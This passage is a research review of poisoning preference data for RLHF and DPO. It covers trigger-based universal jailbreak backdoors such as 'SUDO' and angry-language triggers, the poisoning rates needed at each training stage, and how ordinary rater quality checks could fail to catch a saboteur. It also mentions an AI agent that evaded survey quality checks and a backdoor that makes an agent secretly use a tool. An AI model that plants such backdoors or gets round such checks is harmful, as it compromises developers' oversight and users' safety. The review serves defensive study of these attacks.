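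A model can also learn to prefer an answer without becoming likely to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. The hostility then appeared in 30% of one model's answers to new prompts about AI, but in only 7% of another's. DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of two answers, and training can widen it by making the losing answer less likely, so the winning answer may remain too improbable to appear. Best-of-N training is more dangerous here because the policy learns to write whatever the reward model selects.

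Poisoning for criticism was harder than poisoning for praise, partly because the clean reward model trained on Anthropic's data tended to score criticism lower. It scored the poisoned answer above the original winner 30% of the time when the answer praised the target and 14% of the time when it criticised the target, so the poison had to change the scores more for criticism. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean reward model trained on Reddit's data slightly favoured criticism, at 67% against 62% for praise, yet three of the five weakest results came from that dataset.

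Results also vary widely between models and targets, so an experiment on one model and one target is a poor guide to others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs promoted a company, a politician or a political topic. The promotion was attached to a common phrase, "What do you think?", so this was technically a backdoor. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to 82 points in another, and larger models weren't reliably safer. Within a single model, Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points and mentions of Trump by 86.

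Fu and colleagues found that mentions grew exponentially with the poisoning rate. In the three models they examined, each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency of mentions by 1.8 to 6.2. By this formula, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would increase mentions by only 6–20%, from a starting point below 1%. This appears to contradict the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

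None of these experiments was designed to make a model unsafe for everyone, so the evidence about broad loss of safety is indirect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, but most answers were still harmless.

To make a model more harmful in general, an attacker's labels would have to outweigh the honest labels about harm. Suppose that raters prefer the safer answer in 73% of safety comparisons. If an attacker flips 5% of all the labels in these comparisons to favour the more harmful answer, the figure falls to 68%, and the reward model still favours safety. The attacker would need to flip 23% to bring the figure down to 50%, where the reward model would favour neither answer. Tests of the reward model and the policy would probably reveal a problem by that point.

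An attacker who controls the reward could do broad damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice made models misbehave well beyond the subject of the advice. In a related case, where the misbehavior came from training on insecure code, further training on 200 good examples removed it. A single rater has far less influence than a grader that scores every answer, but a vendor that supplied all the labels might have similar influence.

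## How can a rater plant a universal jailbreak?

A rater who wanted to make a chatbot harmful for everyone would have to outweigh thousands of honest labels, and testers would probably notice the result. A backdoor avoids both problems, because honest raters never use the trigger and the chatbot still refuses harmful requests from testers who don't know it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. People normally have to search for one, and it may work for some requests and fail for others. Rando and Tramèr tested whether a rater could plant a universal jailbreak, a backdoor whose trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests on any topic. Their trigger was the word "SUDO", named after a command that lets a computer user act as an administrator.

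### The attack and its assumptions

The attacker in the experiment is an ordinary rater on a project like Anthropic's. The rater ends harmful requests with "SUDO" and labels the more harmful answer as the safer one, but can't write the answers, change other people's labels or alter the training method.

The attack first has to corrupt the reward model $r$. On an ordinary prompt $x$ it should still score the safe answer higher, but the trigger should reverse the order:

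$$r(x,\,y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x,\,y_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad r(x+\text{SUDO},\,y_{\text{safe}}) < r(x+\text{SUDO},\,y_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Rando and Tramèr simulated the rater using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data, about 42,500 comparisons. They picked some comparisons at random, added the trigger to each prompt and reversed the label. Then they trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. They started with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then trained a reward model and finally ran PPO.

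Two of the paper's assumptions help the attacker. Nobody checks the labels, and the prompts used to train the reward model are reused in the PPO stage, so the policy also trains on prompts that contain the trigger. Both assumptions match the process Anthropic described in 2022. Filtering out harmful prompts wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because this dataset exists to collect them.

In the simulation, the attacker also couldn't tailor the prompts or answers to the model under attack, because other people had already written the prompts and other models had produced the answers.

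### Half a percent corrupts the reward model

Rando and Tramèr measured how often the reward model scored the safer of two answers higher, on about 2,200 test pairs with and without the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
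| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 212 poisoned pairs were enough for the trigger to make the reward model slightly favour the harmful answer. If the trigger reversed every judgement of a reward model that is right 74% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 26%. The reversal was therefore almost complete at a poisoning rate of 5%.

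Without the trigger, accuracy didn't fall in the 7B model and fell by less than 2 percentage points in the 13B model, so a developer's usual tests would probably have found nothing wrong. The choice of trigger made little difference, as six others, including a single dollar sign, followed much the same pattern. Poisoning the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness was not consistently better than poisoning random pairs.

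### The finished chatbot needs about 5%

Corrupting the reward model helps the attacker only if PPO passes the corruption on to the chatbot. To test this, Rando and Tramèr gave each finished chatbot 224 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger. A clean reward model then scored the answers without seeing the trigger.

At a poisoning rate of 4%, the chatbots remained safe even with the trigger. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes at 5%, ten times the rate that had been enough to corrupt the reward model, and became stronger at 10%.

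Two changes reduced the share of data that had to be poisoned to 3%. One was to run PPO over the data twice, though the resulting backdoor was weaker than one made with 5% poisoned data and a single pass. The other was to poison only conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder but spread little to other subjects, so it wasn't really universal.

The published sample answers give some reason to doubt how useful the backdoor would be. When asked whether to run over a person blocking the car, the 13B chatbot trained with 5% poisoning agreed once the trigger was present. But this and many of the other triggered answers briefly endorse harm without giving instructions that would help someone cause it. In several samples, the chatbots trained with 10% poisoning replied with only three dots to prompts that lacked the trigger. A harmlessness score wouldn't penalise that, but users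 would notice. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

### Why PPO resists

For PPO to train the backdoor into the policy, the policy must first write a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, since PPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The reward model must then score that answer clearly above a refusal. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap between the two scores was small at 0.5% poisoning and widened as the poisoning rate increased.

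This also has to happen often. At 0.5% poisoning, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so the policy is rarely trained on it. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits how far the policy can change.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that honest raters disagree so much that RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels, which may help it withstand poisoned ones. That doesn't explain the gap between the stages very well, though, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and it was easy to poison.

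### Poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning

PPO also seems to have made the backdoor universal, as Rando and Tramèr conclude. When they trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone, on data that was 5% or 10% poisoned, the trigger didn't work on new prompts and topics. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate particular answers, whereas in PPO the model tries many answers of its own, and a poisoned reward model can reward any harmful one.

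Later results suggest that the cause was partly their data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on a set that included 4,500 clear refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of these (2%) by adding the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with over 90% of harmful test requests that contained the phrase. The pattern was probably easier to learn because a clear refusal and a compliant answer differ much more than two typical answers in Anthropic's 2022 data.

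The backdoor trigger planted during supervised fine-tuning almost stopped working when Sanderson and colleagues went on to train the models on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO. Poisoning only the reward model's data also failed, even at a 5% poisoning rate. But when they poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model's data, the trigger worked after PPO in all but the smallest of their four models, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

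Poisoning both the examples and the reward model makes sense because PPO trains the policy on answers it generates itself. The poisoned examples teach the policy to write harmful answers when the prompt contains the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewards those answers. If only the reward model is poisoned, the policy seldom writes anything harmful for it to reward.

The result raises doubt about the 5% figure, because Rando and Tramèr also used their poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning. They state that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too, so the two papers disagree, possibly because Sanderson and colleagues' thousands of explicit refusals made their policies less likely to produce a harmful answer. Either way, if a developer reuses the preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning, each false label affects training twice.

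### DPO and the choice of pairs

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found that when they poisoned pairs at random, attacking DPO required poisoning about 4–5% of them, much like PPO. DPO has no separate reward model for the corruption to pass through, which might have made it easier to poison. They tested three 7B models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 42,500 comparisons.

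They then gave the attacker more information. They trained a model on the clean data with DPO, found the pairs where it most strongly favoured the safer answer, and poisoned those. GPT-4 rated the answers to 200 prompts containing the trigger on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the average ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
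|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

For Llama 2, poisoning a chosen 0.5% of the preference pairs was about as effective as poisoning 4% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues emphasise this result, but it is close to a best case for the attacker. On GPT-4's scale, 3 means engaging with the request without giving anything glaringly inappropriate, and 4 means including clearly prohibited content, so the attack's average of 3.4 is only a partial jailbreak. After two passes through the training data, the same attack scored 2.1. For Mistral and Gemma, it took a chosen 1% or so to match 4% at random.

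A contractor couldn't normally choose pairs this way, because it requires the full dataset and a trained copy of the model. An attacker might use an open model as a stand-in, but the best pairs were largely specific to each model. Of the top 0.5% of pairs for each model, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured this overlap but didn't test how well pairs chosen using one model would poison another.

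Random poisoning is closer to what a contractor could do, and in newer models it sometimes works at lower rates. Sanderson and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model from 2025, using DPO on data in which they had poisoned random pairs. The trigger produced harmful answers to 93% of test requests when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned, and to all of them at 2%. It also worked on every request when they poisoned 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusals in supervised fine-tuning, which is about 22 examples.

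However, a poisoned preference learned through DPO doesn't always show up in the model's answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried reversing labels on Mistral without a trigger. Even when they chose which pairs to flip, they had to flip 25% of the data to do as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no information in the data about which answer is safer. The 25% is close to the 23% that the rough calculation in the previous section gave for cancelling the raters' preference for safety. But it is still more than 10,000 pairs, and no rater could supply that many unnoticed, whereas an attack with a trigger needs far fewer.

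### Why a lower beta helps the attacker

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2 was easier to poison when DPO's strength parameter $\beta$ was low. This seems to contradict the minimum number of flips that Yang and colleagues derived, because their formula divides by $2\beta$.

But $\beta$ also changes the pull of the honest labels. The same researchers give the relevant quantities for log-linear policies in a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). For a pair with feature difference $v$ and implied score gap $z$, they are

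$$\text{push from one flip}=\beta v, \qquad \text{curvature}=\beta^2\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,vv^{\top}.$$

The curvature measures how quickly the labels' opposing push grows as the weights move away from where training would have stopped without the flips. A flip moves the weights a distance roughly equal to its push divided by the total curvature, and this distance is proportional to $1/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ halves the push but cuts the curvature to a quarter, so the same flips move the weights twice as far.

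The minimum number of flips then falls as $\beta$ falls, which helps the attacker. For a target at a fixed distance from the clean policy, the pull that the flips have to cancel shrinks roughly with $\beta^2$, and dividing it by $2\beta$ gives a minimum that shrinks roughly with $\beta$. The theory and the experiment therefore agree at least on the direction of the effect.

### Triggers that people might really use

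"SUDO" is a convenient trigger for an experiment, but it would look odd to anyone reading the data. Fu and colleagues, who ran the PoisonBench tests in the previous section, compared several triggers by how much they increased mentions of Tesla in Llama 3 8B. "SUDO" raised them by 97 percentage points and "energy saving mode" by 94, but "What do you think?" raised them by 6 and "please" by 7. Words that don't fit the context tended to work best, probably because honest prompts also contain words like "please", and the model learns from their labels that these words have no special meaning.

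In a separate PoisonBench test, Fu and colleagues reversed the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on several qualities, and added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompts. Across 22 models, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a scale where Llama 3 8B normally scores about 63. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

In all six model families that Fu and colleagues tested in several sizes, the larger versions lost more points on average across four qualities. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average loss rose steadily from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 points at 32 billion. Larger models may simply have had higher scores to lose, and Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between 7B and 13B models, but neither study suggests that size protects a model.

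Harmlessness is the quality that matters for a jailbreak. Fu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's data. The trigger lowered harmlessness by 23 points after training with DPO and by 16 points after IPO, a related method that is less prone to overfitting.

A trigger can also work in cases the attacker didn't include in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues marked poisoned prompts with the years 2024 and 2025, and clean ones with 2022 and 2023. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from 63 to about 27 on prompts marked with the poisoned years. It was nearly as low, at 28 and 32, for 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training.

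*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the secret word with anger, so the backdoor should open when a violent request comes with angry language. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write over 5,000 angry sentences about subjects from sport to legal disputes. They added a representative selection of these to violent prompts and reversed the labels on those prompts. An angry person could set off the backdoor without knowing it exists. The table compares this attack with "SUDO" on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO.

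| Harmful answers to | SUDO, 1% | GREAT, 1% | SUDO, 10% | GREAT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent requests with a trigger from training | 71% | 69% | 87% | 86% |
| Violent requests with new angry sentences | 48% | 72% | 51% | 86% |
| Normal prompts | 24% | 24% | 28% | 28% |

The backdoor responded to anger in general, not only to the sentences in the training data. In a further test, a model that had refused a violent request complied 75% of the time when the user followed up with up to three angry messages.

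However, the 72% overstates the effect of the angry triggers. The model poisoned with "SUDO" had never seen them in training and still gave harmful answers to 48% of the same requests. By that comparison, training on anger added 24 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%. All the models also answered about a quarter of normal prompts harmfully, so their safety was poor even without a trigger.

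Dutta and colleagues also report success with PPO at a poisoning rate of only 1%, far below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 66% of violent requests with new angry sentences and to 62% of requests containing "SUDO". It probably helped that the attack concentrated on violent requests, as the murder backdoor did on murder, and that it also poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning.

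### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

Rando and Tramèr doubted that an attacker could realistically poison 5% of the data, but as the section on access showed, a busy rater in 2022 could have come close to that share of a company's comparisons. Whether one rater could still poison enough data depends partly on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of comparisons as datasets grow. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the attacker would have to supply 50,000 if the attack needs 5%, but only about 2,100, or 0.2%, if it needs the same number as in the 2023 experiment.

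The experiment offers one piece of evidence that the share matters. With 3% poisoning and two passes of PPO, the policy was trained on prompts with the trigger about 2,550 times, more often than in one pass with 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. But training on 1,280 prompts twice is different from training on 2,550 separate ones, so the comparison is weak evidence.

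Research on other stages of training suggests the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

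Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B through supervised fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a tool. In 161 training runs on Qwen3 4B, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It became common with about 1,000 or more, regardless of the amount of clean data.

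*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) doesn't fit this pattern. It followed backdoors from pretraining through all the later stages of training. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training. If those rates are shares of the training text, the largest model was trained on about 10 million poisoned tokens, over 20 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive later safety training.

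None of these three studies used preference data. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test always included exactly as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which had no bearing on whether the model should refuse. In a preference dataset about harmlessness, by contrast, honest comparisons about harm may outnumber the poisoned ones by 20 or even 200 to one.

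There is still some reason to expect that the number of poisoned comparisons needed stays nearly constant as honest ones are added, both for the reward model and for DPO. The honest comparisons teach a general preference for safe answers, which the poisoned ones have to overcome when the trigger is present. Once the model has learned that preference well, more honest comparisons without the trigger should strengthen it only slightly. The closest direct evidence comes from the chatbot votes in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the number of false votes mattered more than their share. But that attack had no trigger, and it changed a fact in the model's answers instead of switching off refusals.

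Whether a larger dataset dilutes the attack during PPO depends on how the developer runs it. If the policy trains on every prompt once, it trains on the trigger the same number of times however many clean prompts are added. If it trains for a set number of steps on randomly drawn prompts, that number depends on the share of prompts that contain the trigger, so adding clean prompts would dilute the attack. If the developer wrote new prompts for PPO, none of them would contain the trigger.

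The backdoor experiments on preference data described above can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters, because each kept the size of its dataset fixed, so both rose together. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two effects by holding the number of poisoned pairs constant and adding honest comparisons about harm.

Outsiders who can write training prompts may still be able to plant a jailbreak when training uses no preference labels. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers to mathematics, science and coding problems. About 200 poisoned prompts, or 2% of the data, raised the share of harmful answers from 9–25% to 60–76% when the trigger was present. They say the number of poisoned prompts needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but their three datasets had only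 8,000 to 13,000 examples each.

For DPO, 5% now looks too high as an estimate of how much data an attacker needs to poison. Poisoning a random 1–2% has worked on several small models, and a single rater could once have supplied that much. The original doubt is more justified for PPO, especially if the developer uses separate, clean data for supervised fine-tuning.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a leading 2026 model. Such a model usually goes through more training stages, any of which might weaken a backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and then PPO, a backdoor planted during DPO survived. But they had also poisoned the reward model for PPO, so it is still unknown whether the backdoor would have survived with a clean one.

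## What do ordinary quality checks catch?

Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody would check the poisoned labels, but most labelling projects check raters' work in some way, mainly to find people who rush, guess or misunderstand the guidelines. In each common check, someone compares part of a rater's work with a standard and acts on the difference.

| Check | What it measures | What it compares with | What usually follows |
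|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Answers to sample tasks before hiring | The developer's answers | An offer, more training or rejection |
| Gold question | Answers to test tasks hidden in the normal work | Known answers | A warning or removal, sometimes new labels for recent tasks |
| Attention check | Whether the rater followed a simple instruction | The only correct response | Exclusion |
| Time on task | Seconds spent on each task | Typical or plausible times | A closer look, or deletion of the labels |
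| Agreement | Labels on tasks that several people did | Other raters' labels | Less weight for the rater, or removal |
| Expert review | A sample of finished work | The reviewer's own judgement | Acceptance or return of the batch |
| AI detection | Written text, pasting, signs of automation | Patterns typical of people | Exclusion or dismissal |

### Tests with known answers

OpenAI used an entry test to recruit InstructGPT's raters. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the test had a "soft" cut-off at 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a far stricter search for people to judge summaries, which kept 8 of 200 Mechanical Turk workers. Choosing them in advance cost less than discarding bad labels afterwards. The eight agreed well with one another, but they could still agree on a wrong answer.

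An entry test shows how people work when they know they are being tested. Gold questions keep testing them during the job, and people won't notice these questions if they are well disguised. Developers tend to choose easy gold questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, used four items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly.

Gold questions have to be easy because honest raters disagree so much about ordinary ones. Suppose each question has two choices and a rater must get at least 8 out of 10 right to pass. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while an honest rater who gets 95% of clear-cut questions right passes 99% of the time. If the ten questions were ordinary preference pairs, and the same rater matched the official answer on 73% of such pairs, that rater would fail more than half the time. Easy gold questions therefore catch people who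 don't read, but they seldom reveal that someone has misunderstood a difficult rule.

Attention checks test only whether someone is reading. In *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter*, one question asked for participants' favourite colour but told them to select green. The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research, and only 31 of 1,141 failed the study's attention or comprehension checks.

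Results on Mechanical Turk can be much worse. *MisinfoEval* (2024), a study of misinformation, recruited 9,262 workers whose previous customers had approved at least 98% of their work. The workers had to write down how many posts a news feed contained and how many they needed to interact with. Only 4,950 passed the study's checks.

Time on task is even easier to check, since the software already records it. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites earlier evidence that survey respondents who fail attention checks are also more likely to rush. But the recorded time only shows how long the page was open, so a time check can miss a careless rater who watches television between clicks and flag an experienced one who is quick and accurate.

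### Estimating error rates without known answers

Gold questions use paid time on tasks whose answers the developer already has. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any true answers. They were working with patient records, but their model became a standard tool for combining online workers' labels.

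The model describes each rater with a table of error rates, usually called a confusion matrix. For each possible true label, the table lists the probability that the rater will give each label. Suppose three raters decide whether a chatbot's answers are harmful or safe.

| Rater | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmful | Says "harmful" when the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 90% | 10% |
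| B, random | 50% | 50% |
| C, reversed | 10% | 90% |

For one answer, A votes "harmful" while B and C vote "safe". A majority vote would label it safe. The Dawid-Skene model instead asks how probable these three votes would be if the answer were harmful, and how probable if it were safe. If half of all answers are harmful, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{0.9\times 0.5\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.5\times 0.1}=81.$$

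The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore almost 99%. B's vote contributes a factor of 0.5 to both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. C's vote for "safe" is as strong a sign of harm as A's vote for "harmful", because C is wrong as often as A is right.

The model has to estimate the tables and the true labels together, using an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM). EM normally starts by taking the majority vote on each item as its true label. It calculates each rater's table from those provisional labels, uses the tables to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

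This works because patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy. If two raters are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, whichever label is correct, and their errors are independent, then

$$2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Suppose an honest rater, D, who is right 80% of the time, replaces B. A and D will agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 18%, and D and C on 26%. Working backwards from those three figures gives accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for D and 10% for C.

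But it also gives a second solution, in which A is right 10% of the time, D 20% and C 90%. Both solutions fit the agreement figures equally well. EM settles on the first because it starts from the majority vote, so it relies on most raters being honest. If reversed raters outnumbered honest ones, EM could assign high confidence to reversed labels.

The original trio is even harder to sort out. B agrees with each of the others half the time, and A and C always give opposite answers, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether A or C is reversed. A few gold questions, which have known answers, would settle it. The method is still used with this kind of help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of two AI raters, starting from 400 examples that people had labelled.

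Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turned the table into a single score for finding "spammers", by which they meant raters whose labels don't depend on the truth. In the harmfulness example, let $\alpha$ be the share of harmful answers that a rater calls harmful and $\beta$ the share of safe answers that the rater calls safe. The score is

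$$S=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2.$$

A perfect rater scores 1, rater A scores 0.64 and rater B scores 0. Someone who always clicks "safe" also scores 0, since $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. If 95% of the answers are safe, that person is right 95% of the time, which is more often than rater A, so a check on accuracy would miss the problem. Ipeirotis (2011) described a worker who may have used a similar shortcut when sorting websites by age rating, and who labelled pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience.

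C also scores 0.64, the same as A, because squaring removes the minus sign. Raykar and Yu did this on purpose. They call reversed raters "malicious" but don't want to remove them, because EM can flip their labels back. An attacker who reversed every label would therefore do little harm to a project that used the method properly.

The method has three weaknesses for preference data. It assumes that each rater has the same error rates on every item, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out. This assumption fails for a rater who reverses labels on only one subject. The method also assumes there is a true answer, so it treats an unusual but sincere preference as an error. Finally, it needs several people to label the same items, so it couldn't have worked on Anthropic's 2022 data, which had one person per conversation.

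### Does removing bad raters help?

*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026), a study of political arguments on Reddit, shows that these checks are useful but can easily mislead. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to label posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight workers per post. They accepted only people from four English-speaking countries who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%.

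In a small trial, 80% of labels matched the majority, but this fell to 75% and 71% in the first two full batches. Rizoiu and colleagues looked through the work and found that a few very productive workers were labelling without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule. Approval rates had not screened them out because many customers on the platform avoid rejecting bad work, for fear that workers will give them bad reviews.

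The researchers had also tried an entry test with ten posts. Of the 47 people who took it, 11 scored at least 80%, and workers then completed only 20 of the 1,600 available tasks. So the team compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the other seven workers on the same post. They removed anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time, and agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

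Those figures overstate the improvement because they leave out posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. With every post included, agreement rose from 67% to 76% in one batch and from 60% to 72% in the other. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing people who disagree with the majority always increases agreement with the majority. Later batches are more convincing evidence of improvement. For these, Rizoiu and colleagues admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time on 20 or more labels, and agreement averaged 74% before filtering.

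The 25% limit was also lenient. Choosing evenly at random among three labels would match the majority about 33% of the time. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were "neither", so a worker who always chose that label would have passed even the 50% limit. The 25% rule mainly catches people who overuse a rare label. To catch workers who always choose the same label, *MisinfoEval* dropped anyone who gave one label on more than ten tasks in a row.

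Removing the raters who disagree most doesn't always make the results more reliable. In *LC-Score* (2023), 26 Mechanical Turk workers compared how difficult texts were to understand. Excluding the workers with the lowest agreement didn't help at any cut-off, probably because their disagreement was honest.

Rizoiu and colleagues call the workers they removed "malicious", though in the terms used here they were careless. Raykar and Yu use "malicious" for anyone whose labels are reversed, whatever the reason. A high detection rate for "malicious" workers in this literature is therefore not evidence that a check would catch someone trying to plant a backdoor.

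### What developers did with preference data

Anthropic's early project checked its labels very little. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They spot-checked the writing, which was easier to assess, and banned a few workers for very poor data. They didn't filter workers by label agreement. A rater who wrote thoughtful conversations but reversed the labels would probably have passed these checks.

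Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same answer about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues considered this poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. Lodoen and Orchard mistakenly present the 63% figure as agreement among the crowdworkers.

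The largest reward model was trained on the workers' labels but agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if the workers' errors were mostly scattered.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a public safety dataset, checked its labels much more closely. It employed 70 full-time raters through a data company, and each had to pass a test before getting a contract. The company's quality team reviewed every labelled pair. The researchers then inspected samples and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They also discussed the raters' questions with the company almost daily for part of the project. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

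That is good evidence that feedback can correct misunderstandings. But average agreement across a whole batch is a poor way to find one bad rater. If 70 people share the work equally and one of them reverses every label, the average falls from 90% to about 89%. The review of individual pairs would have to catch that person.

Coyne attributes the difference between projects to the raters' purpose. Testing raters against the developer's answers makes sense if their job is to apply the developer's preferences to new cases, as at OpenAI, but if they are supposed to represent the public, removing those who disagree makes them less representative. Anthropic hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", so it had some reason to be lenient. A strict agreement check would make sabotage harder, but it would also remove honest people with unusual views.

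Companies now disclose much less about their checks. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found that only the early GPT, Claude and Llama projects described their use of human feedback well. For Llama 2, Meta tested applicants' reading and writing skills and their understanding of the guidelines, and content managers approved the labels by hand. Both steps seem to have applied to the example answers that people wrote, and it is unclear whether Meta did the same for its 1.4 million comparisons.

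The documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about how OpenAI selects raters, and those for Gemma and Qwen don't cover the subject. Chalkidis suggests this may be partly because developers increasingly use AI feedback, which leaves less human labelling to describe. The survey stops at GPT-5, from August 2025, and no similar survey appears to cover the models of 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the leading developers now check labels as closely as the BeaverTails team did, or as lightly as Anthropic did in 2022.

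### When a chatbot does the rating

Most of these checks assume that only an attentive person will pass them, which is no longer true. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in surveys by itself. It gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded a comprehensive set of quality checks. Surveys differ from preference labelling, but the two use many of the same tests and recruit from some of the same platforms.

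Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study by Prolific of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a machine had probably written. The figure was about 16% among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, although most of that 16% were so poor that simple scripts probably produced them.

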